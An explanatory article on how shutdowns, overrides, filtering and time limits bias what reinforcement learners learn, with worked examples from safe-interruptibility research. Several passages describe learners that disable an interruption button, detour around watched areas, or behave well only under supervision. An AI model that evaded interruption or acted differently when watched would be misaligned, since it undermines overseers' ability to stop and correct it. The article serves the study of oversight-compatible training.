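# How stopping, overriding and filtering episodes biases what reinforcement learners learn

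## Reinforcement learning and the ways an overseer can cut in

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the learner, tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical score, the reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. Training is divided into episodes, also called rollouts or trajectories, each of which is one run of the learner from a starting state to a stop. In practice, a supervisor may press an off-switch during an episode, a safety system may take over the controls, a timer may run out, or a filter may discard the finished episode. Simple accounts leave these events out and assume that every episode runs to its natural finish. When such events are more common in some situations than in others, they change the learner's estimates of what its actions are worth, and therefore its behaviour.

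### States, rewards and values

At each step $t$ the learner is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a set of probabilities for each state. The learner's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

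The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step. Random stops that occur everywhere at the same rate therefore act roughly like a lower $\gamma$. They make the learner more short-sighted without singling out any particular place or action, unlike state-correlated stops, which are more likely in some states or after some behaviour.

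The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage of the action is $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. A learner with correct Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q-value. Errors in the Q-values therefore harm behaviour only when they change the order of the actions, which raising or lowering every action's Q-value by the same amount does not do.

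### How a learner gets its estimates

The simplest way to estimate a value is Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the episode stops, computes the return $G$, and moves the estimate a little towards it: $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[G - V(s)]$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Over many episodes, the estimate comes close to a plain average of the returns. If something cuts an episode short, the missing rewards count as zeros in that average unless the trainer corrects for them.

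Bootstrapping doesn't wait for the whole return. It uses the learner's own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards not yet seen, so the target becomes $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. This is less noisy and works in the middle of an episode, though a mistake in $V(s')$ then spreads backwards to the states that lead there. At the end of an episode there is no future left to estimate, so the code carries a yes-or-no marker, "done", and the target is

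$$r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{done})\,V(s').$$

Setting the marker to 1 declares that everything after this point is worth exactly zero. A good deal hangs on whether that is true.

Algorithms also differ in which policy they evaluate. On-policy methods, such as Sarsa, learn about the policy that produced the data. Sarsa's target is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the learner takes next, even if that action is exploratory. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, learn about a different policy. Q-learning's target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so it estimates the value of acting optimally even while the learner does something else. For small problems with a table of Q-values, its estimates provably converge to the optimal values if every action keeps occurring in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

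Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, in the direction that raises the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Actions followed by a return above the baseline $b$ become more probable, and actions followed by a lower return become less probable. A common baseline is the estimated value of the state, which turns the last bracket into an estimate of the advantage. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over episodes in the proportions in which the current policy produces them. An overseer who swaps actions or removes episodes changes that average, even though the code that computes the gradient stays the same.

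Language models fit the same scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of one), and the policy as the model's next-token probabilities. One response is one episode, and the reward typically arrives only at its end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those preferences, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer or run tests, and the reward is simply right or wrong. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that value-based methods such as Q-learning are awkward to apply because the network is built as a policy, and gives GRPO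 (group relative policy optimisation) as a representative policy-based method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and gives each the advantage $(R - \mu)/\sigma$, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Removing one wrong answer before the calculation changes the other seven scores to $+1.58$ and $-0.63$.

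### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard small example of an intervention that changes what a learner prefers. A robot can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. The reward for carrying is larger because that job is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, and the robot gets no reward for that trip.

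Their diagram shows walking out as a separate step with no reward. The sums below count a whole trip against a spell of sorting and leave out discounting. Without the human, going out is worth 1 and sorting 0.6, so the robot should go out. With the human,

$$Q(\text{go out}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.5 < 0.6 = Q(\text{sort}).$$

After twenty trips, ten dry and ten wet, a Monte Carlo learner has collected a total of 10 and estimates 0.5 per trip, so it stays in. A policy-gradient learner also learns to stay in. If it goes out half the time, its average return is 0.55, which gives going out an advantage of $-0.05$ and sorting $+0.05$, and each update makes trips a little less likely. Without the shutdowns, the average would be 0.8, going out would have an advantage of $+0.2$ and sorting $-0.2$, and each update would make trips more likely.

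If the human stops a fraction $p$ of trips, the estimate for going out is $1-p$, and the robot switches to sorting only once $p$ passes 0.4. At $p = 0.3$ the estimate has dropped to 0.7, but the behaviour hasn't changed. Now suppose the human also shuts the robot down during half of its indoor spells. The estimate for sorting falls to 0.3, the estimate for going out stays at 0.5, and the robot goes out again. The extra interruption restores the original behaviour in this example because stops are now spread evenly, so being outside no longer correlates with being stopped.

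Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, and the human attaches no penalty to the shutdown. The reward the agent misses when it is shut down is enough to bias what it learns.

Staying indoors is a mild outcome, since the robot only avoids the place where people stop it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a version in which the learner can also disable the interruption mechanism. The learner moves through a small grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Half the time, a tile on the way holds it in place until the episode ends, at most 100 steps after the start. A button off the direct path switches the tile off. The return is near $-100$ if the learner is held and not far below $+50$ if it reaches the goal, so a detour of a few steps to the button raises the expected return by tens of points. Any method that is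 good at maximising the reward will therefore tend to find the button. Leike and colleagues wanted a learner that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and such a learner would not press it.

### Five things to do with an intervention

After the human carries the robot indoors, the trainer must decide how to represent that trip in the training data. The trainer has five basic choices and can combine them.

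- **Record it as an ending.** The data show a termination, after which no reward can follow. The wet trip has a return of 0, and the estimate for going out is 0.5, as above.

- **Record it as a truncation.** The data show a cut from outside the task, after which reward could still have followed. A bootstrapping learner fills the gap with its own estimate. Let $V$ be the value of standing outside. Half the trips supply a target of 1 and the other half supply $V$ itself, so the estimate settles where $V = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V$, which gives $V = 1$. (This assumes that the robot's state doesn't include the weather. If it did, the learner would have no completed wet trips to estimate from.) *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, illustrates the difference with a race stopped after some number of laps. Under termination the learner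 should optimise for exactly that many laps; under truncation it has reason to drive as if the race went on.

- **Override the action.** The episode continues, but for a while the overseer's action replaces the learner's: the policy picked "carry the box" and the robot went indoors. The effect depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms ignore such modifications completely, while others learn to avoid the ones that lower their reward.

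- **Delete the episode.** Only dry trips remain, and the estimate is 1. That happens to match the original task because the rain has nothing to do with how well a trip was going. An overseer who stops the trips that are going badly would leave an average that is too high, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

- **Penalise it.** If each shutdown costs the robot $c$ points, going out is worth $0.5 - c/2$. At $c = 1$ that is zero, and the robot has even more reason to stay in.

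Unlike the other four choices, a penalty changes the reward function. Murphy notes that added reward terms can in general change which policy is best. For example, a football-playing robot with a bonus for touching the ball may touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The known safe form is a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, because the sum of such bonuses along an episode cancels down to a constant. A fixed penalty for each shutdown has no offsetting term. A penalty can also depend on who is watching. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the learner loses points for stepping on a certain tile only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the learner can observe when this is so, so the return gives it a reason to avoid the tile only under supervision.

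### When a shift counts as bias

The estimate of 0.5 for going out is the correct average if a human fetches the robot whenever it rains, but it is off by 0.5 if nobody does. Whether the estimate is biased depends on which of these situations the learner was supposed to learn about. To decide that, we need to know whether humans will still intervene at deployment and, if so, whether the learner should plan around the intervention.

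If the human steps in only because the prototype isn't waterproof, and the production model is, then the right value for going out is 1, and a robot trained on the shutdowns loses 0.4 each time it stays in. If the shutdowns are permanent and the owner wants as much useful work as possible, the right value is 0.5, and always staying in beats always going out. A robot that can see the rain from the door can do better by carrying on dry days and sorting on wet ones, for an average of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 = 0.8$. A correction that hid the shutdowns from this robot would send it out in the rain. Time limits raise the same issue. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends showing the learner how much time remains when the limit is part of the task, and bootstrapping past the cutoff when the limit is only a convenience for training.

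Some systems will always be subject to interventions, and ignoring them is dangerous. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose navigation policy remembers past observations. A remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system can take over temporarily and then hand control back. During the takeover, the policy's commands have no effect, but its memory keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres it did not choose, and the risk of collision after the handback rises. They tried three designs that feed information about the interruption into the policy. The best design cut collisions after interruptions by 74% relative to the ordinary memory-based policy, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. In this setting the learner should take overrides into account,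 so a method that made it act as if they never happened would be unsuitable.

The off-switch is harder to classify, because it too remains after deployment, but its designers don't want the learner to plan around it. DeepMind (2017) wrote of its gridworld that the agent should always cross the tile and risk interruption, and never use the button. Orseau and Armstrong likewise want a learner that acts as though it will not be interrupted again, even after many interruptions. But they make an exception for scheduled stops, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 a.m. They want the robot to allow these shutdowns and to arrange its current work so that they do little harm, and they thought this might require a completely different solution.

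## When an intervention is recorded as the end of the task

Suppose an overseer watches some parts of the learner's world and not others. Whenever the learner arrives in a state $s'$, the overseer ends the episode with probability $h(s')$, the hazard of that state, and the training code sets the "done" marker to 1. The learner keeps the reward for the step it has just taken. Its bootstrapped target is therefore $r$ with probability $h(s')$ and $r + \gamma V(s')$ otherwise, which averages to

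$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,(1-h(s'))\,V(s')\big].$$

This is the ordinary value equation with $\gamma(1-h(s'))$ in place of $\gamma$. A Monte Carlo learner, which counts the missing rewards as zeros, arrives at the same values. More data brings the estimates closer to these values, so longer training doesn't remove the shift.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives a general way to represent endings by making the discount a function $\gamma(s,a,s')$ of each transition. A transition that is certain to end the task has a discount of zero, and one that ends it with probability $\beta(s')$ has a discount of $1-\beta(s')$. White treats the discount as part of the learner's objective, separate from the rules for how the world moves between states. Under this definition, a trainer who logs interventions as terminations changes the objective even if the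 reward function stays the same.

If the hazard is the same everywhere, only the overall discount changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.01$, the discount falls to 0.9801, and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that matter, drops from 100 to about 50. This can still reverse a choice between near and far rewards. Without the stops, a reward of 1.5 that is 40 steps away is worth slightly more than a reward of 1 that is 5 steps away (1.00 against 0.95), but the stops reduce these values to 0.67 and 0.90.

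### A short watched route and a long unwatched one

A hazard that varies from place to place discounts some routes more than others. Say a goal is worth 1 on arrival. One route takes 4 steps through a watched area with $h = 0.1$ at each step, and the other takes 8 steps that nobody watches. The learner's estimates are

$$0.99^4 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^8 \approx 0.92,$$

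so it takes the detour. Without the overseer the short route would be worth 0.96 and would win.

Any hazard above 1% per step reverses this choice, because the two routes tie when $(1-h)^4 = 0.99^4$. At 10% per step, the learner would take an unwatched route of up to 45 steps to avoid the 4 watched ones. In the warehouse, the human had to stop more than 40% of trips before the robot changed its behaviour, because the alternative was worth only 0.6. A lower hazard is enough here because the alternative is nearly as good as the original route and the hazard compounds, so a 10% chance at each step stops 34% of trips before they arrive.

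The detour is a mistake only if the overseer leaves after training. In that case, bootstrapping wherever an episode was cut off would have kept the short route's estimate at the correct 0.96.

A human overseer usually remembers what happened earlier in the episode, and then the hazard depends on more than the current state. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who adds up hidden costs $c$ for bad behaviour and becomes more likely to end the episode as the total $C$ grows. If $\rho(C)$ is the chance of an ending, then

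$$Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + (1-\rho(C))\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a',C+c(s',a'))\big],$$

and the survival probability $1-\rho(C)$ again acts as the discount.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game. The car earned rewards for overtaking. A simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins, and the learner could discover this only from how its episodes ended. A standard policy-gradient learner scored 5.3, and one that also received a flat penalty for each ending scored 5.9. Their method, which estimates the hidden costs, gives the policy the running total as an input and uses the survival probability as the discount, scored 8.7, or 6.9 without that discount. They then fitted a model of the passenger to 512 terminations by five human supervisors, and removing the discount cut the score from 8.3 to 5.9. Because the passenger is a permanent part of this task, the hazard-adjusted discount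 is the right one, and estimating it well helps the learner drive. Adding a flat penalty to the method helped less reliably. It raised the score in a small version of Space Invaders from 9.7 to 11.8 but lowered it in Breakout from 8.2 to 5.1.

### When every step costs something

In the equation for $V(s)$, the hazard changes the target by $-\gamma\,h(s')\,V(s')$. When $V(s')$ is positive, as it has been so far, a cut removes future gains, so the learner steers away from it. The learner steers towards a cut when $V(s')$ is negative, because the cut removes future losses.

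Suppose the learner loses 1 point per step, reaching the goal ends the episode without a reward, and there is no discounting. Walking to the goal takes 8 unwatched steps, so the learner loses 8 points. It can instead wait in a watched spot, where the overseer ends the episode with probability $h$ at each step, so it loses $1/h$ points on average. At $h = 0.1$ it would lose 10 points by waiting, so it walks to the goal. At $h = 0.2$ it would lose only 5, so it waits for the overseer to stop it.

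White found a similar failure with a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step carried a penalty of 1 point, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning added a small extra penalty. White wanted the pickup to mark the end of a subtask. When the discount was zero in the state "at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard", the taxi collected the passenger, then repeatedly drove off one square and came back, never delivering anyone. Each return cut off all later penalties, so the loop, at $-2.6$, appeared better than finishing the trip. Applying the zero discount to the act of picking up the passenger, which happens only once, solved this, and the taxi finished with a total of $-8$. It still approached the platform without taking the next drive into account. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, enough of the later penalties counted for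 the taxi to arrive facing the right way, and the total improved to $-7.7$.

When a task can end, the zero point of the reward scale therefore affects which policies are favoured. In a task without endings, adding a constant $c$ to every reward shifts every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and changes no choice. In a task that can end, $c$ is added only for the steps before the end, so a positive constant favours policies that last longer and a negative one favours policies that finish sooner.

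### Walking robots and the bonus for staying upright

Designers of simulated walking tasks routinely use such a constant. The episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns a fixed survival bonus for every time step it stays up. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated walker ten times with each of three bonuses (0, 1 and 5) and scored every policy without the bonus. The bonus of 1 did clearly best. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus, training got stuck on policies that fell forward.

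The standing robot behaves as the equation predicts when most of a state's value comes from the episode not having ended yet. In a similar case from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a one-legged hopper trained with $\gamma = 1$ actively stayed in place to collect its bonus. The falling robot is harder to interpret. Its reward included forward speed, minus penalties for effort, collisions and strained joints, so a quick lunge may have yielded more reward than a long and clumsy attempt to walk. But a good gait should earn a positive reward at every step even without the bonus, and Reda and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of discovering a basic gait. I expect both effects to matter early in training, when the learner has only clumsy attempts to compare.

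Ending episodes can also help with that discovery. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, removed the survival bonus from a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid, and trained them with and without ending the episode at a fall. Only the robots whose episodes ended at a fall learned to move forward. A good walker doesn't fall, so the rule leaves the best policy unchanged and spares the learner from exploring what it can do on the ground. The walker of Reda and colleagues did not learn without a bonus, but the two groups used different simulators.

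### Ending episodes on purpose

Some designers want the learner to avoid interventions. A supervisor may be available only during training, to catch a robot before it breaks something. Unlike in the case of the waterproof warehouse robot, the danger remains after the supervisor has gone, so the robot should still avoid situations where the supervisor had to step in.

Sun and colleagues study a problem in which the learner must collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separate total of safety costs within a budget. They end the episode as soon as the learner exceeds the budget, and add a final reward $r_e$. For deterministic tasks of fixed length, they prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in this shortened task is also the best safe policy in the original. This is because a policy that stays within the budget collects the same reward in both tasks, while one that exceeds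 it gets only the reward it had collected by then plus $r_e$, and a sufficiently low $r_e$ makes that total worse than the best safe policy's.

How low $r_e$ must be depends on the task's other rewards. In one of their tests, the learner had 32 steps to cross a maze without touching lava. It earned 30 points for each step at the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. A learner that hasn't found the goal can save up to about 3 points by stepping into the lava early, so a termination reward of zero would make the lava attractive to it.

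Sun and colleagues' method succeeded ten times out of ten in an easy maze and eight times out of ten in a hard one. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits the safety cost at each update, succeeded four times in the easy maze and never in the hard one. Early termination doesn't account for the whole difference, because the method also included a recurrent network that summarised the learner's recent steps. Sun and colleagues added the network because early termination limits how many states the learner sees, which they consider its main drawback. A random explorer whose episodes ended at the lava covered far less of the map than one that could walk through the lava.

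### A guarantee for when the supervisor has gone

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method called SAILR and proves a result about how the policy behaves without supervision.

1. The learner proposes an action. The supervisor, which is a program, estimates how much this action would raise the risk of reaching an unsafe state, compared with what a backup policy would do.
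2. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over and steers to safety.
3. The learner's data stop at the action it proposed. They show a move into an absorbing state, which the learner can never leave and where it earns nothing, along with a penalty of 1.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on these data.

All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an ending can never save the learner from future losses. Suppose training produces a policy $\hat\pi$ whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in this modified task. In the simplest case, with exact risk estimates and a threshold of zero, Wagener and colleagues show that without the supervisor

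$$\text{risk}(\hat\pi) \le \text{risk}(\text{backup}) + \varepsilon, \qquad V_{\pi^*} - V_{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon.$$

Risk here is the probability of entering an unsafe state, with later entries counting for less. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability, weighted the same way, that a comparison policy $\pi^*$ would have triggered the supervisor.

The first bound holds because a policy loses at least 1 point each time it triggers the supervisor, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can trigger it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The second bound limits how much reward the learner can lose by avoiding the supervisor. When the comparison policy triggers the supervisor, the modified task takes away 1 point plus all of the policy's future reward, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. If the supervisor would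 have stopped the best policy 1% of the time, the learner may lose up to 2 points plus $\varepsilon$. If it would have stopped that policy half the time or more, the bound gives no guarantee about performance.

The proof also requires that the learner have at least one action that avoids intervention wherever the supervisor can step in. Otherwise the learner may earn more by triggering an intervention. Wagener and colleagues give an example in which a step earns 1 point and leads to a state where every action triggers the supervisor. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which is more than the alternative of 0. A larger penalty fixes this example, but discounting shrinks the penalty if the intervention comes later. After 100 steps, a penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.37, and no fixed penalty is large enough for every task.

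Their experiments with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, support this. The robot earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. One supervisor predicted the height a single step ahead and ended the episode if the prediction fell outside a slightly narrower range. The robot trained with this supervisor never broke the rule in training but was consistently unsafe without it, so a clean record under supervision is weak evidence of how a robot will behave alone. Wagener and colleagues think the likely reason is that the supervisor stepped in too late, when no action could still prevent a violation. A second supervisor planned 16 steps ahead. The robot trained with it committed orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than those trained with the constrained methods they compared, ran about as well as one trained with constrained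 policy optimisation, and stayed safe on its own. Any nonzero penalty was enough with this supervisor, while the one-step supervisor needed a fairly large one.

### Avoiding the overseer without doing the task

In all of these methods, the learner also has a reward for the task itself. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines a learner whose only reward signal is the intervention. An emergency stop ends the episode and gives $-1$, and every other step gives 0. Any policy that never triggers the stop therefore gets the highest possible return, 0, even if it does nothing useful.

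How much this matters depends on when the overseer intervenes. Only the expert's policy avoids intervention if the overseer stops every action that differs from an expert's, but almost any policy avoids it if the overseer objects to just one action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how much it matters by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies that both keep interventions to a minimum. In one of their tests, the overseer stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method that learns only to avoid interventions produced a lander that stayed away from the ground.

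Their own method, RIFT, starts from an existing policy, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations, and charges the learner for departing from it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-h(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the chance of an intervention, which may now depend on the action too, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\omega$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. When $\omega$ is small, the learner puts avoiding interventions first and then chooses, among the policies that do so, one close to $\pi_0$. The lander trained this way learned to land. RIFT also beat the avoidance-only method on a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker, by the widest margin when the starting policy was good and the overseer's stops carried little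 information about the task. All the overseers in these tests were programs.

The starting policy has to supply whatever the interventions leave out. Pronovost and colleagues checked this by training a starting policy on the intervention signal alone. Its success rate was nearly 50%, and RIFT barely changed it.

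## Time limits and the value of what was cut off

A time limit looks neutral. It stops every episode after the same number of steps, $T$, whatever the learner is doing, and no overseer has to judge anything. But it stops the learner wherever the learner happens to be at step $T$, and that depends on the policy. The hazard of a state is the share of visits to it that fall on the last step:

$$h_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s_T = s)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_\pi(s_t = s)}.$$

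Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues give an example in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If a learner spends the whole episode in its starting state, that state has a hazard of $1/T$. If the learner always leaves, the starting state has a hazard of zero, and the time limit cuts episodes off in other states.

The episodes that the limit cuts off also change as the learner improves. A simulated walker that falls over after 50 time steps never reaches a limit of 1,000. Once it can walk, the limit ends every episode, usually mid-stride. If the trainer records these cutoffs as terminal states, the learner starts to underestimate the value of good walking just as it begins to walk well.

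A robot that earns 1 point per step for balancing a pole, with $\gamma = 0.99$, can expect a value of 100 if there is no time limit. The robot is in nearly the same state throughout, so a limit of $T$ steps gives a hazard of about $1/T$ at every step, and the value estimate settles at $1/(1-\gamma(1-1/T))$. That is 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps and 75 for a limit of 300.

### Two kinds of limit

If the limit belongs to the task, the learner needs to see the clock, because the value of a state depends on the number of steps left, $k$, counting the current one. The target for $v(s,k)$ is

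$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task ends or } k = 1,\\ r + \gamma\, v(s',k-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the limit only makes training easier, for example because frequent restarts show the learner more varied situations, the target at the limit must include the future:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends,}\\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the limit.}\end{cases}$$

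Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. It works because the full value of a state splits into the rewards before the cut and the value of the place where the cut happened:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v_\pi(s_T) \,\big|\, s_t = s\big],$$

where $G_{t:T}$ is the discounted sum of the rewards up to the limit. A target of $r$ at the limit drops the second term. For the pole balancer, that removes about 90 points from a state 10 steps before the limit, but only 5 points from a state 300 steps before it.

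Confusing the two kinds of limit can lead a learner to choose the wrong action. In Pardo and colleagues' "last moment" problem, the learner starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point for each step it spends there. If the episode lasts 10 steps and nothing afterwards matters, the best plan is to stay for 9 steps and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. A learner that can't tell which step it is on can't follow this plan. Jumping at a random step would lose it 3.5 points on average, so it does best to stay in A. If the limit is only a training convenience, the losses in B continue forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, jumping is then worth $1 - 0.99 \times 100 = -98$, even on the tenth step.

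### A value that is wrong for both tasks

A learner that can't observe the time remaining and doesn't bootstrap at the limit can end up with value estimates that fit neither the time-limited task nor the unlimited one. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. Each move has a penalty of 1 point, staying put has none, and the episode ends at a goal or after 3 steps. The learner starts in a random cell and uses Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.99$.

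Away from the goals, two thirds of the updates bootstrap from the next cell. The other third happen at the limit, where the target is only the cost of the move. The estimate therefore settles at

$$v(s) = \tfrac23\big(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\big) + \tfrac13(-1) = -1 + 0.66\,\max_{s'} v(s').$$

A cell next to the large goal is worth 49, because moving into the goal ends the episode anyway. The formula gives 31.3 for a cell two steps from the goal, 19.7 at three steps and 12.0 at four. The table compares these estimates with the correct values for two example cells.

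| Cell | Correct if the 3-step limit is part of the task (3 steps left) | Learned without a clock, with cuts logged as endings | Correct if there is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps from both goals | 0 (stay put) | 12.0 (go to the large goal) | 44.6 (go to the large goal) |
| 2 steps from the small goal, 6 from the large | 17.8 (go to the small goal) | 11.5 (go to the small goal) | 41.7 (go to the large goal) |

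The value of 12.0 is too high for the 3-step task, since the learner can't reach either goal in time, and much too low for the task without a limit. In the experiment, the standard learner always headed for the closest goal, even when it had too little time left to reach it. The learner with a clock stayed put when time was too short. The learner that bootstrapped at the limit went for the larger reward.

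The excess value comes from cells that the learner can't reach in time. Monte Carlo learning avoids this excess because it uses complete returns, but without a clock it still can't learn to jump at the last moment.

### Learners with a clock

Pardo and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on larger tasks. PPO is a common policy-gradient method that learns a value function alongside the policy. They gave some learners the remaining time as an extra input.

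In one task, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point for getting there. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a crash. The learner with a clock took risks according to the time and distance left. Learners without a clock could only base their risk-taking on the car's position, and different training runs settled on different poor strategies.

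On 19 standard simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, PPO performed better and more consistently when it received the clock as an input. PPO without the clock often kept up at first and then levelled off, for instance with the two-legged walker and the humanoid. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the learners reaching the time limit more often as they improved, which gave them inconsistent returns for states that looked the same. When rewards were not discounted, PPO without the clock often failed badly.

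With a limit of 300 steps per episode, a one-legged hopper also learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This gains distance if only those 300 steps count, but it would make a hopper that had to keep going fall over.

### Learners that bootstrap at the limit

To study tasks that have no real time limit, Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper and the walker in 300-step episodes and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping at the limit clearly beat standard PPO, even when standard PPO was trained in the usual 1,000-step episodes. They report that the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even when trained in 200-step episodes.

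They also built a task that never ends. A ball earns 1 point for pushing a cube to a target, and a new target then appears elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The learner with bootstrapping reached far more targets, probably because the standard learner often got no reward after the first target and so had little incentive to leave the ball and cube well placed for the next one.

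The last experiment concerns replay buffers, which store old transitions so that the learner can train on them again. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large buffer could greatly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid where the learner lost 1 point per step and episodes stopped after 200 steps. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size hardly mattered.

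The proposed explanation is that a stored cutoff records the state an older policy had reached when its time ran out. Because the agent lost a point at every step, these old cutoffs also looked like a way to avoid losing more. A larger replay buffer keeps these records in use for longer.

Reda and colleagues repeated the test with TD3, an off-policy method, and a different physics simulator. Bootstrapping at the limit again significantly improved results, especially for a four-legged "ant" and the half-cheetah, which reached the limit more readily. This fits the explanation, because the half-cheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, so every one ends at the limit.

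### How current software records a cut

These experiments date from 2018 and 2020. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the fix as standard for off-policy methods, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

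The software has to report whether an episode terminated or was truncated. OpenAI Gym, for years the usual interface, did not separate the two clearly. Its successor, Gymnasium, sends a separate signal for each, and by default its TimeLimit component sends the truncation signal when the steps run out.

Even with both signals, there is an easy mistake to make. Many learners, including PPO, combine prediction errors from several steps:

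$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. The old "done" marker did two jobs here. It removed $V(s_{t+1})$ from the current error, and it stopped errors in the next episode from affecting this one. At a truncation, the code should do only the latter.

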